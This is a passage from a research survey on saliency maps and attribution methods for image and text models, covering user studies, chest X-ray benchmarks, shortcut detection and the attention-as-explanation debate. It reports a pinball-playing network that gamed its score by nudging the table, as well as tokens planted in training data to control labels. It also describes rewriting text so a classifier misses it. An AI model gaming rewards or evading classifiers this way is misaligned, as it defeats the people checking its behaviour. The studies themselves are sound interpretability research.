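The researchers conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model, and that only the concept scores led warned participants to reject it. The results in their table are slightly more favorable to the maps. Unwarned people with SmoothGrad rated the faulty model 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions, and the researchers mark this result as statistically significant. The maps made people less sure of the faulty model, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company would probably not withdraw a product because its testers were undecided.

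The same paper also compared the maps without participants, and the results suggest that hesitation was reasonable. The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands in which a hospital tag marked one age group. They used structural similarity to measure how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67 for models that relied on the tag, and 0.46 to 0.56 for models that didn't. A bright tag on the map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise found high attribution scores on watermarks whether or not training had made the watermark informative.

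When the signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only about 0.2, even for the models that relied on the blur. Maps can also reveal little about this reliance if none of the inspected images contains the signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still detect unknown signals, but its evidence comes from an automatic score, not from people using the maps.

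### Why the results differ

The favourable results mostly come from tasks in which the explanation contains the information people need. A map shows location, so it can help a user tell whether a classifier uses the dog or the snow. Checking whether the dog is really a Great Pyrenees requires knowledge about dogs, which the map doesn't contain. The map can't even confirm that the network has good evidence, since some pixels also support a wrong answer.

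Nguyen and his co-authors list further tasks outside images in which attributions helped people, including judging whether film reviews are positive, spotting fake reviews and predicting the risk of low blood oxygen from medical records. People can judge the meaning of words and medical measurements for themselves, but inputs that people understand aren't enough to make attributions useful. In a study of house prices that they also cite, attributions helped little and sometimes did harm. For images, they cite an experiment in which Integrated Gradients did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces.

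Adebayo and colleagues report that in the experiment in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, LRP maps improved participants' understanding of a classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output for new images.

The task may also explain why a map that doesn't depend on the model did harm in one study but not in another. People who have to learn how a model behaves from maps will be misled by an unrelated map. Participants in the experiment by Nguyen's team could ignore the map and judge the label from the photograph.

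### Automatic scores and ratings

If automatic scores could predict which maps help people, researchers could skip most of these experiments. Nguyen's and Kim's teams reported discouraging correlations, but only for scores that measure how well a map locates the object. Neither team compared people's performance with deletion curves or with retraining tests such as ROAR. Grad-CAM had been listed among the methods that pass the weight-randomization test, but it still wasn't useful for judging labels.

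In their 2020 study, Adebayo's team also tested maps on a separate classifier of birds and dogs that relied on backgrounds. They compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the background. Integrated Gradients came closest, scoring 0.70, against 0.63 for SmoothGrad and 0.62 for the gradient. Yet among the people who rated the dog-breed classifier, those with Integrated Gradients were the only group that failed to mark down the faulty model. The two classifiers were different, so the comparison is rough, but the method that came closest to the ideal map was the least useful to people, perhaps because its maps were harder to read. Nguyen and his co-authors dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to help.

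People's opinions of an explanation can't replace a test of how well they use it. Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions of the model's output. For film reviews, they estimated that a rise in rating from 4 to 5 changed the students' accuracy by between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues found that people would prefer a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on how risky the use was. Yet participants in the same studies rated their own understanding lower after learning their scores.

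Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and user studies as less common than automatic evaluation. Its own experiment varies how correct the attributions are and asks people to predict the outputs of a model of artificial time series. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from three differently trained models on whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A map could score well on the second question by raising people's trust in wrong answers.

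## Use in medical imaging and in finding shortcuts

In practice, saliency maps have been better at revealing what a model wrongly relies on than at showing doctors where a disease is. Many makers of chest X-ray software display heat maps to help doctors locate disease. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making", and argues that current methods are not, in general, reliable enough to justify clinical decisions.

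### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-ray classifiers in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). One classifier detected pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and another detected pneumonia. The test sets contained 246 X-rays with pneumothorax, each with the affected area outlined, and 601 with pneumonia, each with boxes around the affected areas.

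They treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the marked region. At every cut-off score, they calculated precision (the share of highlighted pixels inside the region) and recall (the share of the region that is highlighted). A perfect map has an area of 1 under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the average results.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
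|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all outlines or boxes in the training and validation data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI starts from Integrated Gradients and adds whole regions of the image in order of their attribution. It was the only method that clearly beat the average outline, which is the same for every patient and uses neither the X-ray nor the classifier. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the disease better with random classifier weights than with trained ones.

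Unlike the classifiers, the networks in the last row were trained with outlines or boxes. Their advantage supports Arun and colleagues' advice to use such a network to locate disease, but it doesn't show that the saliency maps misrepresented the classifiers.

The same team also ran the weight-randomization test, and XRAI failed it on both datasets. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed both times, although it had failed in the experiments by Adebayo's team. The difference probably comes from the threshold, because a method passed if randomizing the weights changed its maps more than switching to another patient's X-ray did. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that mostly reproduces the image gives similar maps for different patients, which makes the threshold easy to meet.

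*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings. The researchers then measured how well the second group and the saliency methods each agreed with the reference.

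They used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is how often the brightest pixel of the map, or the single point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. The two measures can give conflicting results. For example, one map of fluid around a lung had an overlap of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

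Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but in the July 2022 preprint its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 percent. For two findings, collapsed lung tissue and fluid-filled lung tissue, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists', but its hit rate was not significantly higher.

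Some of the shortfall comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Saporta and her co-authors stretched maps of 14 by 14 cells over X-rays that are usually 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across, much wider than support devices such as tubes and wires. The classifier detected these devices almost perfectly, but the map's brightest pixel landed on them only 35.7 percent of the time. In general, the maps did worse on small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings.

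### What a mismatch can mean

When a map misses the outlined disease, the map may be wrong, or the classifier may be using something else in the image. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube. Doctors insert one to treat a pneumothorax, so a classifier can learn to predict pneumothorax from the tube, but much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and get a low score.

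The evidence may also be spread over the whole image. Low lung volumes and signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine suggest that the patient is in hospital, which makes pneumonia more likely, but an outline around the infected tissue leaves this evidence out.

Saporta and her co-authors point out that these possibilities call for opposite responses. If the map is right and the classifier relies on the tube, the hospital should reject the classifier. If the map is wrong and the classifier is sound, rejecting it would lose the hospital a good diagnostic tool, an outcome they call their "nightmare scenario". The overlap score is low in both cases. They conclude that saliency methods should not be used to judge whether a model relies on the right part of the image.

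A good match between a saliency map and the diseased area doesn't prove that the map shows what the model used either. The average outline overlaps with the disease in many patients even though it is the same for every patient, and XRAI located disease best but failed the weight-randomization test.

The same ambiguity affects three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network without knowing which model produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. These maps would not help a doctor find the lesion, but the network may have been using other parts of the scan.

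### Faithfulness tests on breast scans

Deletion tests can evaluate a map without outlines. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much the result depends on what replaces the deleted parts.

The study used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The classifier, a transformer that divides each slice of the scan into patches, was right on 57 percent of the 116 test samples. The study compared several saliency methods with a random order of deletion, using four ways of deleting patches. Two replaced them with black or white, which were far outside the range of brightness in the scans. A third used the lowest brightness in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged and stopped the transformer from using the chosen patches in its calculations.

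The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention proportions across layers and weights them by gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over locations.

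Every method looks about as bad as random deletion when black patches are used, probably because the unfamiliar patches disrupt the classifier. All three methods in the table clearly beat the random order with attention masking. A researcher who had tried only black patches could have concluded that HiResCAM's maps were worthless.

Poolpol and colleagues write that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their results support a milder claim, since the same two methods lead in every column and differ only within the margin of error. The ranking changes more when the comparison accounts for class information. Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, whereas a map of the transformer's last-layer attention is the same for all classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and last-layer attention 0.407, where lower is better. But when the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM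 maps over all three classes, its score rose to 0.475, worse than last-layer attention and not much better than random. To do this, they had to change how Grad-CAM treats negative gradients, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole difference.

In the malignant example shown, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their faithfulness scores differed widely, so a doctor could not have told from the pictures which map to trust.

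### A tag on the horse photographs

Saliency maps have a better record when researchers use them to form suspicions and then test each suspicion in another way. The best-known example is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions.

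The team compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other was an older, non-neural classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses with high accuracy, but their LRP maps for some photographs were completely different. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and it was distinctive to horse photographs.

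The researchers confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This evidence does not depend on LRP's reliability, because it consists only of the classifier's outputs.

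Inspecting thousands of maps one by one is impractical, so the team also developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It shrinks all the maps for a class to the same size, groups similar maps together, and flags classes whose maps fall into clearly separate groups. For horses, it found four groups. In one, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, the maps highlighted the tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide photographs.

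SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes themselves. The network accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

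Another network played a pinball video game better than people do, but its maps showed almost no relevance for the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball passed over the switch repeatedly. Nudging a real table this much would probably end the game.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

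Early in the pandemic, many papers reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used saliency maps and other explanation methods to show that such models relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease.

The researchers had reason to be suspicious before they computed any map. So few X-rays of the new disease existed that the training data were prone to "worst-case confounding", according to a 2021 account from the Allen School, the University of Washington computer science school where they worked. This happens when the images with the disease come from one source and those without it from another. A model can then get the right answer by recognising the source, for instance from the way a hospital marks its X-rays.

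Researchers built a model typical of those in dozens of studies, made hundreds of variants with small changes, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that accuracy dropped on new datasets, and that the researchers then set out to identify the shortcuts. The drop is evidence of a problem even without a saliency map, but it can't show which features caused the problem.

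DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model may do well at a new hospital while still relying on a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. They therefore want explainable AI to be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their reasoning supports auditing a model before use, but it doesn't establish that a doctor can rely on the heat map for an individual patient.

### Would inspecting examples have been enough?

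Casper, who led the benchmark with planted triggers, argues that a map showing which features of one input a model responds to adds little to what someone could learn by examining test inputs and working out which features go with which outputs. He also argues that maps can't help predict how a model will behave on inputs very different from those already examined. He knew of no study that had directly compared using maps with examining test inputs.

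He made one exception, for work by Ziegler and colleagues (2022) on a text classifier. They showed people how much each token in a passage contributed to the classifier's output, which helped them rewrite the passage so that the classifier got it wrong. For example, if a classifier is meant to flag descriptions of injuries and its score depends mostly on the word "bleeding", a writer can describe the same wound without that word. The writer can again check the result independently of the attribution, by running the classifier on the new text to see whether it still flags the injury. The method took a lot of human work and explored only small changes to existing passages, and the researchers said it was hard to scale up.

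Casper's argument fits the pinball case well. The maps showed the researchers where to look, but anyone who watched the network play could have seen it nudging the table. The argument partly fits the COVID-19 case, since the makeup of the data and the drop in accuracy gave reason to suspect a problem without any maps.

It fits the horse photographs less well. Someone could have compared the classifier's scores for horses with and without a tag, but only after suspecting the tag, which nobody had noticed in the years the photographs had been public. The blue borders were even harder to find by browsing the dataset, because the software added them after loading the photographs. The Ferrari test also weakens his point about new kinds of input, since the map of a horse photograph led the researchers to a correct guess about a car with a horse's tag. The map suggested a useful experiment but didn't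 guarantee its result, and a theorem by Bilodeau and his co-authors shows that complete and linear methods can't give such a guarantee.

These cases are successes that researchers chose to publish, so they don't show how often maps fail to find anything useful. In experiments by Adebayo's team, people who had only the maps could rarely reject a model with a spurious signal they didn't know about. A fair test of Casper's claim would give two groups the same faulty model and the same time, but give maps to only one group.

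### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that researchers should build models that people can understand directly. Arun and colleagues report her view that such models need not be less accurate, especially when the input consists of meaningful features. A hospital that predicts risk from age, blood pressure and medical history could use a short list of rules or points. A doctor could then follow the whole calculation without relying on a separate explanation that might not be faithful to it.

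This argument is strong for decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees a heat map on one X-ray can't edit the image and rerun the classifier to check the map, and Saporta and colleagues conclude that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate single decisions. The argument is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Arun and colleagues mention a compromise in which a network first measures features that people can name, such as shape and texture, and bases its decision on those. The choice of features then limits how good the decision can be.

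Lapuschkin and his co-authors, writing in the same year, value explanations for a different reason. They note that scientists have often preferred linear models, even when these were less accurate, because they could learn something from them. An attribution method lets scientists use a more accurate model and still get ideas about what it has found. In their example, a classifier predicted where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences, and attributions showed which short patterns in the sequence had been decisive. Biologists could then investigate those patterns.

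A saliency map used to choose biology experiments doesn't have to be right every time, because the experiment exposes a mistake and the biologist loses only the cost of running it. A misleading map is riskier in diagnosis, where it may lead a doctor to treat the wrong condition.

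## Attributing a text model's output to its words

Readers know what a word such as "not" means, and they can replace it with another word to see whether the output changes. This makes a word's score easier to interpret than a pixel's. But a language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers learned in training. Gradient methods score each of those numbers, and researchers must then choose how to combine the scores into one per token.

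### From many gradients to one score

The gradient at a token has one entry for each number in the token's embedding. To get a single score for the token, researchers average the entries, add up their absolute values (the L1 norm), take the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm), or take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results, so it is gradient times input for a whole token.

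The table compares two imaginary words that both have the embedding (1, 1).

| Way of combining | Word A, gradient (3, −3) | Word B, gradient (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1 |
| L1 norm | 6 | 2 |
| L2 norm | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Dot product | 0 | 2 |

Word A ranks first by the L2 norm and last by the dot product. The L2 norm gives the rate at which the output would change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction. The dot product estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Word A ranks last by this measure because its two entries cancel. This is again the difference between sensitivity and contribution, which *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) also draws for text. The L2 norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against a label.

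Real models show the same disagreement. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BERT classified a film review as positive or negative. The L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the review, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could find support for either answer, depending on the method.

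To test which scores were reliable, they inserted invented tokens into some of the training texts and made those tokens determine the label. BERT models trained on this data were at least 99.7 percent accurate on test texts with planted tokens, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. A good method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest, as in the watermark experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Some of the most popular method settings did poorly even when simple rules linked the tokens to the labels. For BERT, the L2 norm worked remarkably well, although others had dismissed it as too simple. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) adopted it because of this result.

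The L2 norm isn't necessarily the best choice for other purposes, since a test that only checks whether the planted tokens rank highest doesn't penalise a score for having no sign. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compared averaging with the L2 norm on several measures of quality. In one set of its combined results, the L2 norm scored higher than averaging on pairs of sentences (0.800 to 0.772) but lower on film reviews (0.583 to 0.671). Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the scores within each token and found that the choice can also affect the outcome of a randomization test.

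### What an absent word looks like

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline embedding for every token. Common choices are all zeros, the average embedding, and the embedding of a special token for masked or unknown words. The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a word's score. If word A's embedding has two equal coordinates and the output's gradient with respect to that embedding is (3, −3) everywhere, A's score is 0 with the baseline (0, 0), 3 with (0, 1) and −3 with (1, 0).

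The straight line from baseline to input also passes through points that don't correspond to any word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes a variant that follows a curved path closer to the embeddings of real words.

Deleting a word avoids embeddings but changes the sentence. Removing "not" from "The film is not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, while removing "film" leaves "The is not good", which a model would rarely have seen in training. Hooker and her co-authors objected to deleting pixels because unfamiliar inputs can themselves disrupt a model, and Bastings and Filippova note that this objection also applies to deleting words. Another method that Bau Lab describes replaces each word with plausible alternatives. This keeps the sentence natural, but the score depends on the alternative. Replacing "good" with "great" should have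 little effect, while replacing it with "bad" should have a large one.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many text models already compute a number for each word. An attention layer gives the words weights α₁ to α_T, which are never negative and add up to 1, and uses them to average the words' internal representations h₁ to h_T:

average = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_Th_T

Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map and treated the words with high weights as the reasons for the output. In 2019, several papers tested this interpretation, mostly on classifiers with one or two attention layers on top of a recurrent network, which reads text word by word and carries information from one word to the next.

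Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across classification tasks. Even a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on only 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

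They then changed only the trained model's attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. Changing the weights for a patient classified as diabetic did change the output, probably because a few words were strong evidence.

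Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the problem by mixing information between words before the attention layer receives it. In the extreme case, if all the representations are the same vector h, their weighted average is h whatever the weights are. A high weight on "was" then shows where the attention layer picked up the information, which may have come from "waste".

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the representations entering the attention layer by importance. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. With models whose last attention layer weighted whole sentences, about 8 to 12 percent of documents changed label when the highest weight was removed but not when a random one was. In 84 to 90 percent, neither removal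 changed the label.

They also removed attention weights in ranked order, highest first, until the model's label changed. For every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight needed fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, ranking by the weights themselves generally did as well as ranking by the gradient, or better. This supports the explanation that mixing is the cause.

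Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their experiment with altered weights. They argued that a model learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights freely and separately for each text. A film review had 179 tokens on average and the output was a single number, so it was unsurprising that other weights could produce the same number. They added that an attention map can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

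Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In one, they forced all attention weights to be equal. This barely affected performance on two news datasets, so the attention there had little to explain. In another, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between runs, and it varied a great deal for patients without diabetes. They also trained a complete adversarial model to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. It succeeded, although its attention differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.

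The last test gave fixed attention weights to a small network that processed each word without its neighbours. The table shows the network's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
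| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights always helped more than equal weights, so they are not arbitrary. But like ROAR, the test measures which words are useful to a different network, so it is inconclusive about the original model. The adversarial model is also inconclusive, because it is a different model and may work differently from the original.

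Bastings and Filippova cite a more direct result by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to give little attention to certain words that the models demonstrably relied on. Low attention to a word therefore doesn't show that a model ignored it. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the explanation needs to be plausible or faithful, and their own results give reason for caution if it needs to be faithful.

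### Attention rollout

The mixing problem is worse in a transformer, which has attention in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Their method, attention rollout, averages the attention heads of each layer into one table W, whose rows show how much each position takes from every other. Each layer also adds its output to what was already at the position, so they combine W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position keeping its own content. They then multiply the tables of all layers:

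A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Suppose that in layer 1 the last position attends only to "key", and in layer 2 only to itself. Raw attention in layer 2 gives "key" a weight of 0. In the rollout, the last position is half "key" after layer 1 and keeps that mixture in layer 2, so "key" gets a weight of 0.5.

They tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". For 2,000 examples, they compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each token. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. A second method, attention flow, treats the attention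 weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each token. Its results were similar, but doubling the length of a text multiplies its computation by 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it gives the same map whichever output one wants to explain. It also ignores what each head copies and everything the layers do between attention steps. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that raw attention was the only other attribution method Abnar and Zuidema compared with rollout. Its own method combines relevance scores with gradients to produce maps for a chosen class. Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as describing how attention spreads influence, not how the model's internal states change.

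Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who wants to know which words mattered would use attention. Input attribution methods estimate each word's importance directly and usually cover the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step. Computing a gradient takes only one extra backward pass. They also point out that researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, in which case they could use the gradients instead. Their argument is strong for a developer looking for important words, though it doesn't show that every gradient method is faithful. They consider studying what attention does inside a model a separate and worthwhile goal.

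Attention maps are still used as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute over them and uses them to explain predictions in legal cases, but checks them by removing the sentences with the most attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows why such a check is needed. It examined a model that sometimes used a word it had been told not to use. In the hardest cases, "Do not" received 0.6 percent of the attention both when the model avoided the word and when it used it, so the attention weights couldn't explain the difference.

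### Explaining a long answer

A classifier gives one output per text, but a language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. One can explain a single token or the whole answer. For the whole answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score = Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

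This gives one map for the answer but can hide opposite effects. A prompt word that raises the log-probability of one answer token by 2 and lowers that of another by 2 gets a score of zero.

Suppose a prompt says that tickets cost 14 dollars each, Ana buys 3, and there is a 2-dollar fee. The model writes, "The tickets cost 42 dollars, so she pays 44." An attribution map for "44" may mark "42" most strongly. That is correct if the question is how the model chose its next token, but it doesn't explain how the prompt led to 44. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls confusing these two questions the "self-attribution fallacy".

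Scoring only the prompt tokens doesn't solve the problem if the generated text stays fixed. Changing 14 to 15 might have little effect on "44" while "42" is still there, but a model that rewrote its answer should get 47. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore score the influence of every token on every later one and follow it through the generated text. In a simple version, if "14" has a direct influence of 0.1 on "44" and 0.5 on "42", and "42" has an influence of 0.6 on "44", then the total influence of "14" on "44" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Like rollout, this multiplication assumes that influence passes on in fixed proportions.

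The amount of computation depends on the same choices. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 50 forward and backward passes for the summed score, but 25,000 for a separate map of each answer token. Removing prompt tokens one at a time takes 1,001 forward passes, because one pass can score every token of a fixed answer. If the prompt has 40 sentences, removing one sentence at a time takes 41 forward passes.

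More elaborate methods also need more memory. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, reports a runtime of 520 seconds and peak memory use of 47 gigabytes for a model with 14 billion parameters and inputs of 1,024 tokens. An approximation reduced these to 375 seconds and 39 gigabytes but scored slightly lower on faithfulness. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens explained.

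Sentences are also easier to read than hundreds of highlighted tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) suggests that highly scored parts of a document can serve as citations for an answer, and applies the same idea to the "thoughts" that some models write before answering. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studies such reasoning sentence by sentence and finds that the most influential sentences typically plan or backtrack. But checking a single year or name may require finer scores, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TokenShapley*.

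*DeltaTrace* (2026) applies completeness to whole answers. It measures how much a fixed answer's score changes when end-of-text tokens replace the source tokens, and divides that change among the source tokens. These attributions still add up to the full change when grouped into sentences.

Researchers usually evaluate such methods by deleting parts of the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also describes a test of whether the scores predict the effects of other deletions. A sentence can support the answer and still get a low score. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, deleting that sentence will hardly affect the answer "Paris", because the model already learned that fact in training.

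### Words without the rule

Even a correct map of readable words leaves out how the model combined them. In one of the planted rules that Bastings and colleagues used, two invented tokens appeared in every test text and their order determined the label. A perfect map marks both tokens for either label, so it doesn't show that the model compared their positions. Bastings and colleagues also cite work showing that BERT classifiers largely ignored the text of a film review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The number 3 isn't a sign of a bad review by itself, and highlighting each of the four words doesn't show that the model treated them as a rating.

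## How the transformer's token positions help researchers test its inner parts

To learn how a model combines "3", "out", "of" and "10" into a rating, researchers have to examine what it computes between input and output. They have had some success with this in transformers, partly because a transformer keeps a separate vector, a list of numbers, for each token at every layer. A researcher can change one word, see where the vectors change, and copy single vectors from one run to another. Some of the methods depend more on how transformers add up their layers' outputs, and others on people being able to read the text.

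### One running vector per token

Every layer adds something to each token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For one position, the update at layer l is

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and mₗ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small fully connected network. The MLP works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions, and in models that write text from left to right they take it only from the position itself and earlier ones.

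Consider two prompts for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

The natural next word is "Mary" for the first prompt and "John" for the second. Each prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and they differ only at the tenth. Since no position receives information from later ones, the vectors at the first nine positions are identical in both runs, at every layer. The 12 layers produce 14 × 12 = 168 vectors, and only the 5 × 12 = 60 at the last five positions can differ. The cause of the different answers must lie in those 60.

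Photographs rarely allow such a clean comparison, because replacing one object changes thousands of pixels and tends to leave visible edges. Hooker and her co-authors showed how badly a network can perform on images unlike its training data. That problem hardly arises here, since both sentences about Mary and John are ordinary English. The comparison does require the token positions to line up. If one of the names took two tokens, every later position would shift by one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used only single-token names in *Interpretability in the Wild*, their study of this task.

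### Splitting a logit into contributions

The model computes the logit of each possible next token by multiplying the last position's final vector with a vector u that belongs to that token. The final vector is a sum, so the logit is a sum too. For the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John",

score = (u_Mary − u_John) · (token embedding + head outputs + MLP outputs)

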